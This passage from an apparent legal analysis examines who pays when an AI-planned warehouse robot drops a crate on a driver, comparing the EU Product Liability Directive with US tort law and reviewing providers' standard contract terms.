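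A better version released later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so providers can improve their models without conceding a claim. But one lost case could affect many others, because courts may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The European Parliament and Council had especially risky products in mind, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Still, customers who use the same version of a cloud model use identical software, so this would be a natural argument for the next injured person to try.

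### Who the driver can sue

The integrator is liable as the robot's manufacturer. The provider is also liable if the planner was defective, made the robot defective, and was integrated into the robot under the integrator's control.

The Directive defines *manufacturer's control* broadly. A manufacturer controls a component if it builds in or connects the component itself, or authorizes or consents to somebody else doing so. The same rule applies to supplying updates. A manufacturer also keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

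For the crate robot, this means the planner's defects are the responsibility of the integrator, which chose the model, connected it and sells the robot as a machine that plans its own work. If the provider replaces the model overnight under the same name, the integrator probably still has control in the legal sense, because it agreed to a service that works this way. This is hard on a company that can't stop the change, but the driver had no say in the arrangement at all.

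The provider also has control, because it hosts the model and can change it at any time. Both companies can therefore have control over the same planner, and neither can avoid liability on the ground that the other has control too.

If the operator instead connects a planner that the integrator never approved, the integrator would be liable only for the robot's other defects, and the driver would have to sue the new planner's provider directly, as the manufacturer of a defective product. A manufacturer doesn't consent to an add-on merely by leaving a technical connection open, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

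Many model providers are outside the EU. When the provider is, the driver can also sue the importer or the provider's authorized representative. If neither exists in the EU, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. It isn't obvious who counts as the importer of a cloud model, but a European subsidiary that sells access to it is a plausible candidate.

These rules also help when no one can identify a toy's maker, as happened with the AI teddy that the BBC investigated. A shop becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same applies to an online marketplace only if it leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the toy itself or that the seller acts under its authority.

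The driver has three years to start proceedings from the date they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, which for this robot means March 2037.

### Getting evidence about the planner

An injured driver has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be close to impossible for an outsider if the defect were in a neural network, so the Directive gives claimants access to evidence.

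Once the driver shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Photographs of the fallen crate and a witness statement would probably be enough to show plausibility. The driver could then ask for the shelf picture the robot sent, the planner's reply, the integrator's placement tests and the risk assessment. Courts can limit who sees trade secrets and require a company to present complicated material in an understandable form.

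The disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case. If the driver sues only the integrator, the Directive gives no access to the provider's internal error rates, though national procedure might. The driver therefore has a good reason to sue both companies.

National laws will also differ on what evidence courts can order companies to disclose. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. A Finnish company that refused would still take a risk, because the Directive requires courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

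### The presumptions

That is one of five presumptions that can help the driver. The defendant can rebut any of them.

| The court presumes | When | In the crate case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The integrator withholds its placement tests |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot lacks the precautions against falling objects that the Machinery Regulation requires |
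| A defect | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The robot left a crate hanging over an edge, though the integrator may dispute that this was obvious |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A badly placed crate fell on someone below |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the driver shows that the missing element is likely | Nobody can explain why the planner chose that position |

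The first four should usually be enough against the integrator, and the last is the most useful against the provider. The directive lists machine learning as one factor that can make a case too complex for ordinary proof. The driver has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the model works.

Hacker and Holweg describe this as a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof for machine learning. That seems too strong, since the driver must still show that a defect is likely, and the legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid a reversal. Some countries may make proof easier. According to Reed Smith, the proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits that wording.

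To show that the planner was probably defective, an expert could send the recorded shelf picture to the same model version many times. If the planner often puts the crate over the edge, the driver has a good case against the provider. If it never does, that is weaker evidence that the planner is sound, because a planner that makes the mistake once in 1,000 attempts has about a 74% chance of not making it in 300.

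The expert also needs the image, which the integrator may not have kept. Missing records create a presumption of defect only if the law required the robot to log them, and the Machinery Regulation's logging rule doesn't cover this planner. But an integrator that keeps no records in order to protect itself against the driver's claim also loses its best evidence against the provider.

### Defenses for a model provider

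The provider's best defense, which it must prove, is that the robot's defect is attributable to the robot's design or to instructions the integrator gave the provider. It could cite the missing overhang sensor, or a camera that captured the shelf only from straight in front. A general model leaves most of the device's design to the integrator, so the provider will often be able to cite design choices like these.

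This defense works less well if the planner was also defective. A robot with a bad planner and no sensor is defective because of both, and the Directive doesn't specify whether the robot's design has to be the only cause. A court that wanted the driver to be able to collect from either company would probably rule that it does.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This defense suits a company whose brake pads wear out, but it rarely suits a cloud provider, because it isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control.

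Suppose the integrator sells the robot in March, the provider changes the model in June and the crate falls in July. Neither company can defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because the provider made the change and the integrator consented to receiving the provider's changes.

A provider that handed over weights and cannot update them has a stronger defence. If the integrator's later training made the planner unsafe, the provider can argue that the defect arose outside its control. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to give up the ability to fix their models, which is bad for safety. Most cloud providers probably won't give it up, since they have strong commercial reasons to keep hosting.

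A provider that could fix a model but doesn't also risks liability. The defense fails if the defect consists of a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The article isn't limited to cybersecurity updates, though the Directive's recitals mainly discuss those. Under the article's plain wording, a provider that learns its planner misjudges shelf edges and doesn't fix it can't use the defense.

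Finally, a company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. For a cloud model, the relevant time can include the whole period in which the provider controls it, so later discoveries can count. This defense looks weak for the crate planner, because enough test placements would have revealed the problem. Freeman and colleagues list Germany and the Netherlands among the countries that are keeping the defense, but Finland doesn't allow it.

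### Joint liability and recourse

If both companies are liable, the driver can collect the full million euros from either of them. The driver would normally choose whichever is easier to sue and better able to pay. A small integrator may own little beyond its insurance policy, so the provider could end up paying first even if the integrator was mostly to blame.

A third party's contribution to an injury doesn't reduce the injured person's claim, so the companies owe the driver the same amount even though the warehouse let visitors into the aisle. The driver's own fault can reduce the claim, for example if the driver climbed over a barrier. A contract can't limit or exclude liability toward the injured person, so the provider's disclaimers don't affect the driver's claim.

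The company that paid can then seek recourse from the other under national law, which also determines each company's share. If a court assigned 70% of the responsibility to the integrator and 30% to the provider, an integrator that had paid the full 1 million euros could recover 300,000 euros from the provider, unless a contract capped or excluded recourse.

An integrator can't seek recourse from the maker of a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most 10 million euros, counting its partner and linked companies. Google is too large to qualify, but a start-up that sells a grasping model could.

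The rule allowing small companies to obtain waivers of recourse may add little in some countries. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left it out, and the German government said existing contract law made it unnecessary. The argument that the Directive forbids these waivers for large companies because it allows them for small ones is weak, since the Directive leaves recourse to national law and bans exclusions of liability only in relation to the injured person.

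### Becoming a manufacturer by changing a product

A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. If product safety law defines "substantial modification", that definition applies, so the Machinery Regulation provides the test for the robot. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must increase the risk or change the hazard. The new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect. A new ten-year period starts once the modified product is on the market or in service.

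Fine-tuning the planner could determine whether the provider is still liable. It wouldn't determine whether the crate robot's integrator is liable, because the integrator is a manufacturer either way.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that becomes the new provider of a modified model under the AI Act should also count as its manufacturer under the Directive. They think a new system prompt usually changes the model too little for this, but fine-tuning on risky data is enough. They would divide liability by cause. The company that fine-tuned the model would be liable for a mistake that only the fine-tuned model makes, and the original provider would be liable if the original model makes it too. Both companies could be liable if both contributed.

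This is a sensible division, but the Directive may be harder on providers. It treats a manufacturer as controlling any modification it authorizes or consents to, and a manufacturer can't use the later-defect defense for a substantial modification within its control. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service plainly consents to fine-tuning. It could argue that it never consented to the integrator's careless examples, or that the model it supplied was sound. Until courts have to choose between these readings, a provider that hosts customers' fine-tuned models has good reason to test them.

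### If the integrator ignored a use restriction

If the provider's published terms banned safety-critical work and the integrator used the planner in the warehouse anyway, the driver would have the same claim against the integrator, because the robot would be just as defective.

The ban weakens the claim against the provider. It is part of how the provider presented the planner, so it affects how much safety people can expect from it. It also supports the design defense, since using an unsuitable planner above an aisle is a design choice. But the ban can't exclude liability toward the driver, and the planner is still a component of the robot, because whether it is a component depends on the integrator's control and not on the provider's permission.

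The driver can answer that the use was foreseeable. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. A provider that advertises its planner with robots working around people, or receives thousands of warehouse pictures from this integrator, would struggle to call the use unforeseeable. A narrow ban that the provider enforces should therefore protect the provider better than a broad ban that customers routinely ignore.

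The ban would probably matter most in recourse. Because the integrator broke its contract, a national court might leave it with the whole loss instead of letting it recover 300,000 euros. The result would depend largely on which rule the integrator broke. Human review of each high placement might have prevented the accident, but a safe stop on a lost connection wouldn't have. An integrator that broke only the safe-stop rule could therefore argue that its breach didn't contribute to the injury.

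| Facts | Driver's claim against integrator | Driver's claim against provider | Who probably bears the cost, if no contract changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use allowed, sound planner, no overhang check | Succeeds | Probably fails | Integrator |
| Use allowed, defective planner, no overhang check | Succeeds | Probably succeeds | Both |
| Use allowed, overhang check fitted but fooled by a defective new model version | Succeeds | Probably succeeds | Both, with a larger share for the provider |
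| Use banned, defective planner, no overhang check | Succeeds | Uncertain | Mostly or entirely integrator |

### What fault-based law still covers

The Directive leaves national fault-based law in place. The driver would have to use that law to sue the warehouse, because the warehouse didn't make the robot. The driver would also have to prove that the warehouse was careless, for example because it let visitors walk under shelves that nobody had inspected. Fault-based law can also cover losses that the Directive excludes, such as damage to property used only for work.

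A provider can also be liable for fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act as a guide to how careful companies must be. They also cite a 2013 German judgment that required Google to act once it knew its search suggestions were violating someone's rights. By analogy, a provider that had heard from five integrators about overhanging crates and done nothing would be in a weak legal position.

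The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier to prove. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially hasty and favor reviving the proposal.

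In the crate accident, the withdrawal matters most for a claim against the warehouse. The driver has to prove the warehouse's fault under ordinary national rules, even though the warehouse may have the only record of what its staff told the robot to do. The withdrawal matters less for claims against the integrator and the provider, because the Product Liability Directive gives the driver similar help with those.

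## Who pays for an injury under US tort law

If the crate falls in the United States, the driver's claim depends mostly on the law of the state where the accident happens, so the driver could win in one state and lose in another on the same facts. State courts have developed most tort rules case by case. They often consult the Restatements of Torts, treatises that summarize these rules but don't bind any court. If the case goes to trial, a jury will usually decide who was at fault and how much to award.

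### Negligence, design defects and warnings

The driver has three main legal grounds and would probably use all of them at once.

*Negligence* means that a company owed the victim reasonable care, failed to provide it, and caused the injury as a result. The victim doesn't need a contract with the company to sue. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early 20th-century case after which even a pedestrian could sue the maker of a defective car.

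A *design defect* claim concerns the product instead of the company's conduct. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now use some form of *risk-utility test*, which weighs the design's benefits against its dangers. The 1998 Restatement also requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, but few courts have adopted this stricter version. (A separate claim for manufacturing defects covers products that depart from their own blueprint, such as a robot with a cracked gripper. It rarely suits a model, since every copy is the same.)

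*Failure to warn* applies if the maker knew or should have known about a danger that wasn't obvious and didn't disclose it.

Reasonable care and the risk-utility test both involve comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A 1947 federal decision, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, expressed this as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

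where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the injury and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose again that the crate robot makes 0.006 judgement errors an hour that no existing safeguard catches, and that an overhang check would catch 95% of them. Over 20,000 working hours, the check would prevent about 114 badly placed crates. If one in 1,000 of these would have injured somebody, at a cost of 1 million dollars, the check is worth about 114,000 dollars per robot. An integrator that left out a 2,000-dollar sensor would find that hard to explain to a jury, even if the true injury rate were a tenth as high.

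The driver must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If the provider never tested its planner on shelves, for example, the driver must show that testing would have led to a change that kept the crate from falling. This could be difficult with a neural network. But Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

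### Whether the planner is a product

The robot is plainly a product, so product liability law applies to the integrator. It may not apply to the model provider, because strict liability generally covers products and not services, and an API resembles a service. Negligence applies whether or not the API counts as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled whether software is a product.

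The rulings so far concern apps and chatbots, and they conflict:

| Case | Software | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida, 2025 | Chatbot app | Product, as far as the claim concerns the app's design |
| *Ameer v. Lyft*, Missouri appeals court, 2025 | Ride-hailing app | Product |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta*, California trial court | Social media platforms | Not products |
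| *Neville v. Snap*, California trial court | Snapchat | Left open |
| Uber cases under California law | Ride-hailing app | Service in two courts, product in a third |

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for treating platforms as products and describes how California judges have split on the question. The judge in *K.G.M.* said applying product law to social media was like forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The judge in *Neville* called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy".

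In March 2026, the jury in *K.G.M.* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The judge had already dismissed the product liability claims, so the jury decided only negligence, although the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the verdict as a jury applying product liability logic. The plaintiff won without the product claims, which suggests that a provider shouldn't expect too much protection from being called a service.

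In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla. 2025), the judge distinguished an app's design from the ideas and expressions in it. The judge treated missing age checks and characters that imitate human mannerisms as matters of design, so product claims about them could proceed. This distinction helps the delivery driver, because the planner's output is a pair of coordinates that moves an arm, and the driver's complaint isn't about any ideas in that output.

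An older line of cases supports the same conclusion. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after readers ate poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a chart is a technical tool like a compass. A planner that controls where a gripper opens is surely closer to the chart than to the guide.

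The provider's best counterargument is that its model answers each request differently. In a chatbot case in May 2026, Google similarly told a court that dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product claims (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). But a court can judge a design by how often it fails, even if each failure is different. The argument is also weaker for weights installed on a robot, because they are part of a physical object that somebody bought.

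California may soon provide more guidance. The Superior Court of California in San Francisco is handling a group of suits against OpenAI together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. As of early December 2026, the court appears to have issued no public ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

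Whether a claim is classified as design defect or negligence matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests, because the two are proved in quite similar ways under the risk-utility test. A driver who can show that a better planner was feasible at a reasonable cost has most of what either claim requires.

### When a component supplier is liable

If the planner is a product, it is also a component of the robot. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a component supplier liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

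- The component itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the supplier of a component that isn't defective isn't responsible for what its customers build. If it were, a company that sells electric motors to hundreds of manufacturers would have to become an expert in each of their machines. Providers of general models can make an even stronger version of this argument, since their customers build everything from tutoring apps to forklifts.

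*Garcia* tested this doctrine on an AI model. A mother sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. The founders had worked on language models at Google, and she alleged that Google initially built the model behind the app. In May 2025 the judge let the component claim against Google proceed.

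The judge's reasoning doesn't apply to every provider, because the app's use of technology similar to what Google had made public wouldn't have made Google a component supplier. But the mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialized chips. The judge considered this enough to suggest substantial participation. By contrast, an earlier Florida ruling found that a company didn't substantially participate merely by designing car seats with the carmaker.

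Google could also face a claim for aiding and abetting, because the mother alleged that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A Google spokesperson rejected the component theory, saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

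No trial tested either side's version. The judge had to treat the mother's allegations as true when ruling on the early motion to dismiss, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. The ruling shows that a claim against a model's developer can survive such a motion, which gives victims some bargaining power, but it doesn't show that the claim would win.

For robots, much would depend on how closely the two companies worked together. A court following section 5 might sort their relationships like this:

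| What the provider did | Substantial participation? |
|---|---|
| Sold API access to anyone with a credit card | No |
| Published general advice on building robots with the model | Probably not |
| Hosted the integrator's fine-tuning on its standard service | Unclear |
| Trained a version for this robot together with the integrator | Probably, if it helped shape how the robot uses the model |
| Designed the rules for where the robot may put crates | Yes |

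Joint work like Apptronik and Google DeepMind's is the best way for each company to learn about the other's part, but it also exposes the provider to liability for the whole design. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider to answer fewer of the device maker's questions. That advice would be shortsighted if the planner itself is defective, because the provider is then liable however little it helped.

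### Who must warn about the finished robot

A component without defects can still become dangerous when combined with something else. In three asbestos cases, courts divided the duty to warn about that danger very differently.

In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold pumps, turbines and other equipment to the US Navy, much of it without asbestos. The equipment needed asbestos parts or insulation to work as intended, and the Navy added them later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers. The Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer must warn about the combined product if three conditions hold:

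1. Its product requires the other part.
2. It knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

Sharkey compares an AI model to the turbine in *DeVries*. On this view, a model developer may have to warn about dangers that customers add, or build in safeguards against them, once it has reason to know of them. The comparison is useful but goes further than the case. *DeVries* applies maritime law, so state courts needn't follow it, and the Supreme Court rejected a broader rule requiring manufacturers to warn whenever they could foresee that a buyer might add a dangerous part.

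A general chat model doesn't meet the first condition, because it doesn't require a robot arm. A planner made for robots comes closer, because it is useless without a robot. But its provider will usually have good reason to think a company building warehouse robots knows that crates can fall, which makes the third condition hard to meet unless the planner fails in a way robot makers wouldn't expect.

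The Supreme Court's reasoning also applies to the integrator, perhaps more naturally, because the Court thought the maker of the main product was often better placed than the parts maker to warn about the combination. In the crate accident, the robot is the main product and the planner is the part.

California takes a narrower approach. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), which also involved Navy equipment and asbestos, the state's supreme court ruled that a manufacturer generally isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. *O'Neil* would protect the planner's provider if a weak gripper had dropped the crate, but much less so if the planner chose the position from which the crate fell.

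*Webb v. Special Electric* (California, 2016) concerns a supplier that does have a duty to warn but sells to another company rather than to the people at risk. The supplier had brokered asbestos sales to a large manufacturer that used it in pipes. Under *Webb*, such a supplier can meet its duty by warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is aware or should be aware of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people at risk.

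This defense suits model providers well, because they have no practical way to reach a delivery driver. But it depends on the specific danger. A published ban on safety-critical work is only a general warning, and an integrator can't learn from it that the planner misjudges a certain kind of shelf edge. If the provider knows about that problem and the integrator has no way to know, the provider can't reasonably rely on the integrator to deal with it. Nor can it reasonably rely on an integrator that has ignored earlier warnings.

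A missing warning must also have caused the injury. If the integrator had already seen overhanging crates in its own tests and sold the robot anyway, a warning about them would probably not have prevented the injury.

Chatbot cases often involve another person's deliberate act, which makes it harder to show that the developer is responsible. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's intentions and that no warning it had a duty to give would have stopped the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The provider of the crate planner can't make that argument, because nobody in the warehouse meant to hurt anyone.

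### How a jury divides the fault

When several parties contributed to an injury, US juries often assign each a percentage of the fault. *Benavides v. Tesla* is a prominent recent example involving automation. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

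In August 2025 a jury assigned 33% of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If those amounts are 33% of the total, the full compensation was about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

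The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarizes a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla for an accident that the jury blamed mainly on the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December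 2026.

The case shows that a manufacturer may still be liable when the operator was inattentive. A robot maker that blames the warehouse's supervisor could persuade a jury that the supervisor was mostly at fault and still owe a third of the loss, plus punitive damages. The case doesn't show how a jury would divide fault between a model provider and an integrator, since Tesla made both the car and Autopilot.

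The percentages also affect how much the victim can collect, under rules that vary by state. Suppose a jury finds negligence and assigns 50% to the integrator, 20% to the provider and 30% to the warehouse. The driver's loss is $1 million, of which $700,000 is for medical costs and lost income and $300,000 is for pain and suffering. The integrator is bankrupt and has no insurance.

| State's rule | Most the driver can collect |
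|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share, as in Florida for most negligence claims | 500,000 dollars |
| Each company owes the whole loss | 1,000,000 dollars |
| Each company owes all economic losses but only its own share of the rest, as in California for negligence | 850,000 dollars |

Under the second rule, the provider could have to pay the full million despite bearing only 20% of the fault. It could then seek contribution from the warehouse, but would probably recover nothing from the integrator. A large provider selling to many small robot makers therefore has a reason to care whether its customers are insured.

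### New statutes

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It covers companies that developed, modified or used the system, so in California none of the three companies in the crate accident could escape liability by arguing that the planner decided on its own where to put the crate.

AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that its part of the robot didn't cause the accident, or that another company was more at fault. The integrator could therefore still blame the provider for training a bad planner, but it couldn't blame the planner itself as if it were an independent person.

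The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill proposed in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under principles drawn from product liability. Victims could bring this federal claim even where state courts treat software as a service, so the product-or-service question would matter less. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending on January 3, 2027. In the fall of 2026, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, mainly because of rogue AI agents and cyberattacks (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

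Congress could also *preempt*, or override, state law with a federal statute. The effect would depend on the statute's wording. If it displaced only state laws written specifically for AI, it might remove AB 316 but leave the driver's negligence claim intact. A statute that displaced state tort claims without replacing them could leave the driver with no claim against the provider. An integrator should therefore check for new federal legislation before relying on any state's rules.

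### What scholars propose

Since the cases leave so much open, scholars disagree about how courts should develop the law. One approach builds on the component cases. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, proposes several factors for deciding which companies should be liable. Applied to the crate accident, they point in different directions:

| Factor | Crate accident |
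|---|---|
| Relative expertise | The provider knows the planner; the integrator knows the robot and its loads |
| Stage at which safety measures are most efficient | Probably integration, when someone can add an overhang check |
| Context of use | The integrator sells the robot for aisles where people walk |
| Whether the supplier should foresee the use and its risks | Yes for a planner made for robots, less clearly for a general chat model |
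| Participation in the harmful outcome | The planner chose the position, and the integrator's program carried out the command |

The factors are sensible for a court to consider, but they have no fixed weights. Two juries could agree on every factor, and one could still assign the provider 10% of the fault while the other assigns it 40%.

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, partly because product liability requires a sale or distribution. Product liability may therefore not cover harm from stolen models, models that a developer uses only internally, or many open-source releases. Strict liability could also discourage developers from offering useful abilities, because they would pay for all the harm but couldn't charge for all the benefits.

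Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to help victims who can't prove what went wrong inside a company. If a model behaves in a way that "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance", the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The rule would plainly cover a robot that drove into a person, but it is less certain to cover an overhanging crate, especially in a claim against the provider, because a planner that makes one such mistake in 1,000 may be performing exactly as its developer said it would.

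Sharkey favors product liability and attaches importance to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This idea is attractive because it gives the duty to the company it burdens least. It can be hard to apply, though, because the answer may depend on how many robots use the same model, and a small integrator may not know that number. Suppose an overhang sensor costs the integrator 2,000 dollars per robot, while retraining the planner to fix the problem equally well would cost the provider 3 million dollars. If 500 robots use the planner, retraining costs 6,000 dollars per robot, so the sensor is cheaper. If 5,000 robots use it, retraining costs 600 dollars per robot, and the provider becomes the cheapest cost avoider.

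The deepest disagreement is over whether liability encourages companies to test their products. Sharkey expects product liability to force companies to test and discover risks. Ramakrishnan worries that it will discourage testing, because test results can become evidence against the company that produced them and may even support punitive damages. For example, a provider that never measures how often its planner misplaces crates has no record of a high error rate that could be used against it in court.

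Both effects are plausible, and they may apply to different companies. The integrator will probably face a lawsuit whatever its files contain, so it has good reason to find the problem first. A provider with a chance of staying out of the case has less reason to look. Liability alone is therefore unlikely to produce the error rates that integrators need. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts should check developers' safety work before harm occurs. Sharkey expects the best system to combine such regulation with lawsuits.

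### The crate accident in a US court

The driver's strongest claim is against the integrator. An overhang sensor was a feasible alternative design. The integrator also tested only 300 placements before selling a robot that makes 480 in a shift, so it will struggle to show reasonable care. A sign telling visitors to stay out of the aisle might not help its defense, because a jury may conclude that the integrator should have removed the danger instead of warning about it.

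The warehouse may be negligent if it let visitors walk under shelves that nobody had inspected. The driver, who works for another company, can sue the warehouse. If the crate had hit one of the warehouse's own employees, workers' compensation would normally have replaced a lawsuit against the warehouse, but the employee could still have sued the integrator and the provider.

The claim against the provider depends most on what it knew. Five reports from other integrators about overhanging crates would support claims of both negligence and failure to warn. If the provider had instead published the error rate and told integrators to check each placement, it could reasonably have relied on the integrator to make those checks.

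A contract term banning safety-critical work doesn't bind the driver, who never agreed to it. But the provider can use the ban to argue that the integrator misused the planner, and a jury might assign the integrator a larger share of the responsibility for breaking its contract. That argument is weaker if the provider knew that customers routinely ignored the ban.

| Facts | Driver's claim against integrator | Driver's claim against provider |
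|---|---|---|
| Use allowed, sound planner, no overhang check | Probably succeeds | Probably fails, unless the provider took a substantial part in the design |
| Use allowed, defective planner, no overhang check | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds if the provider was careless; otherwise depends on whether the planner is a product |
| Use allowed, overhang check fitted but fooled by a defective new model version | Probably succeeds if the integrator didn't test the new version; otherwise uncertain | Probably succeeds if the provider changed the model without notice or adequate testing |
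| Use banned, defective planner, no overhang check | Probably succeeds | Uncertain |

The integrator would probably pay in both the EU and the United States, but the driver's position against the provider is more predictable in the EU. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers cloud software, allows presumptions in the driver's favor when proof is too difficult, and lets the driver collect the full loss from any liable company. In the United States, the driver may have to prove that the provider was careless, and in a state where each company owes only its own share, a bankrupt integrator could cost the driver half a million dollars. However, a US driver can demand documents even from a provider that isn't a party to the case, while the Directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties. A US jury can also award punitive damages, which the Directive doesn't provide for. A provider that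 hid a known defect might therefore risk more in the United States, but one that wasn't careless would probably still prefer to be sued there.

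## Writing the agreement between provider and integrator

A court can order the integrator to pay the delivery driver, but the integrator's contract with the model provider largely determines who ultimately bears the loss. Unless the two companies negotiate, that contract is the provider's standard terms, which leave almost all of the loss with the integrator. An integrator should understand those terms before deciding which changes to ask for.

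### What the standard terms promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the integrator gets the model "as is" and must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose. Google (2021) makes no commitments about reliability or availability in its general API terms, which also apply to Gemini. For robotics models, Google adds that developers operate their hardware "completely at [their] own risk".

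OpenAI promises slightly more. In its services agreement of May 2025, it warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation gave a maximum rate of badly placed crates, the integrator could hold OpenAI to it, so it makes sense to ask for test results in the documentation and not just in a sales presentation. OpenAI has since issued a version of the agreement dated January 1, 2026, so an integrator should check every clause in the version it accepts.

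All three companies also use a *liability cap*, which limits how much one company has to pay the other under the contract, and *indemnities*, which are promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

| Terms | Most the provider pays | Claims the provider covers | Claims the integrator covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Related to the integrator's inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy |
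| OpenAI, May 2025 | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Related to the integrator's application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
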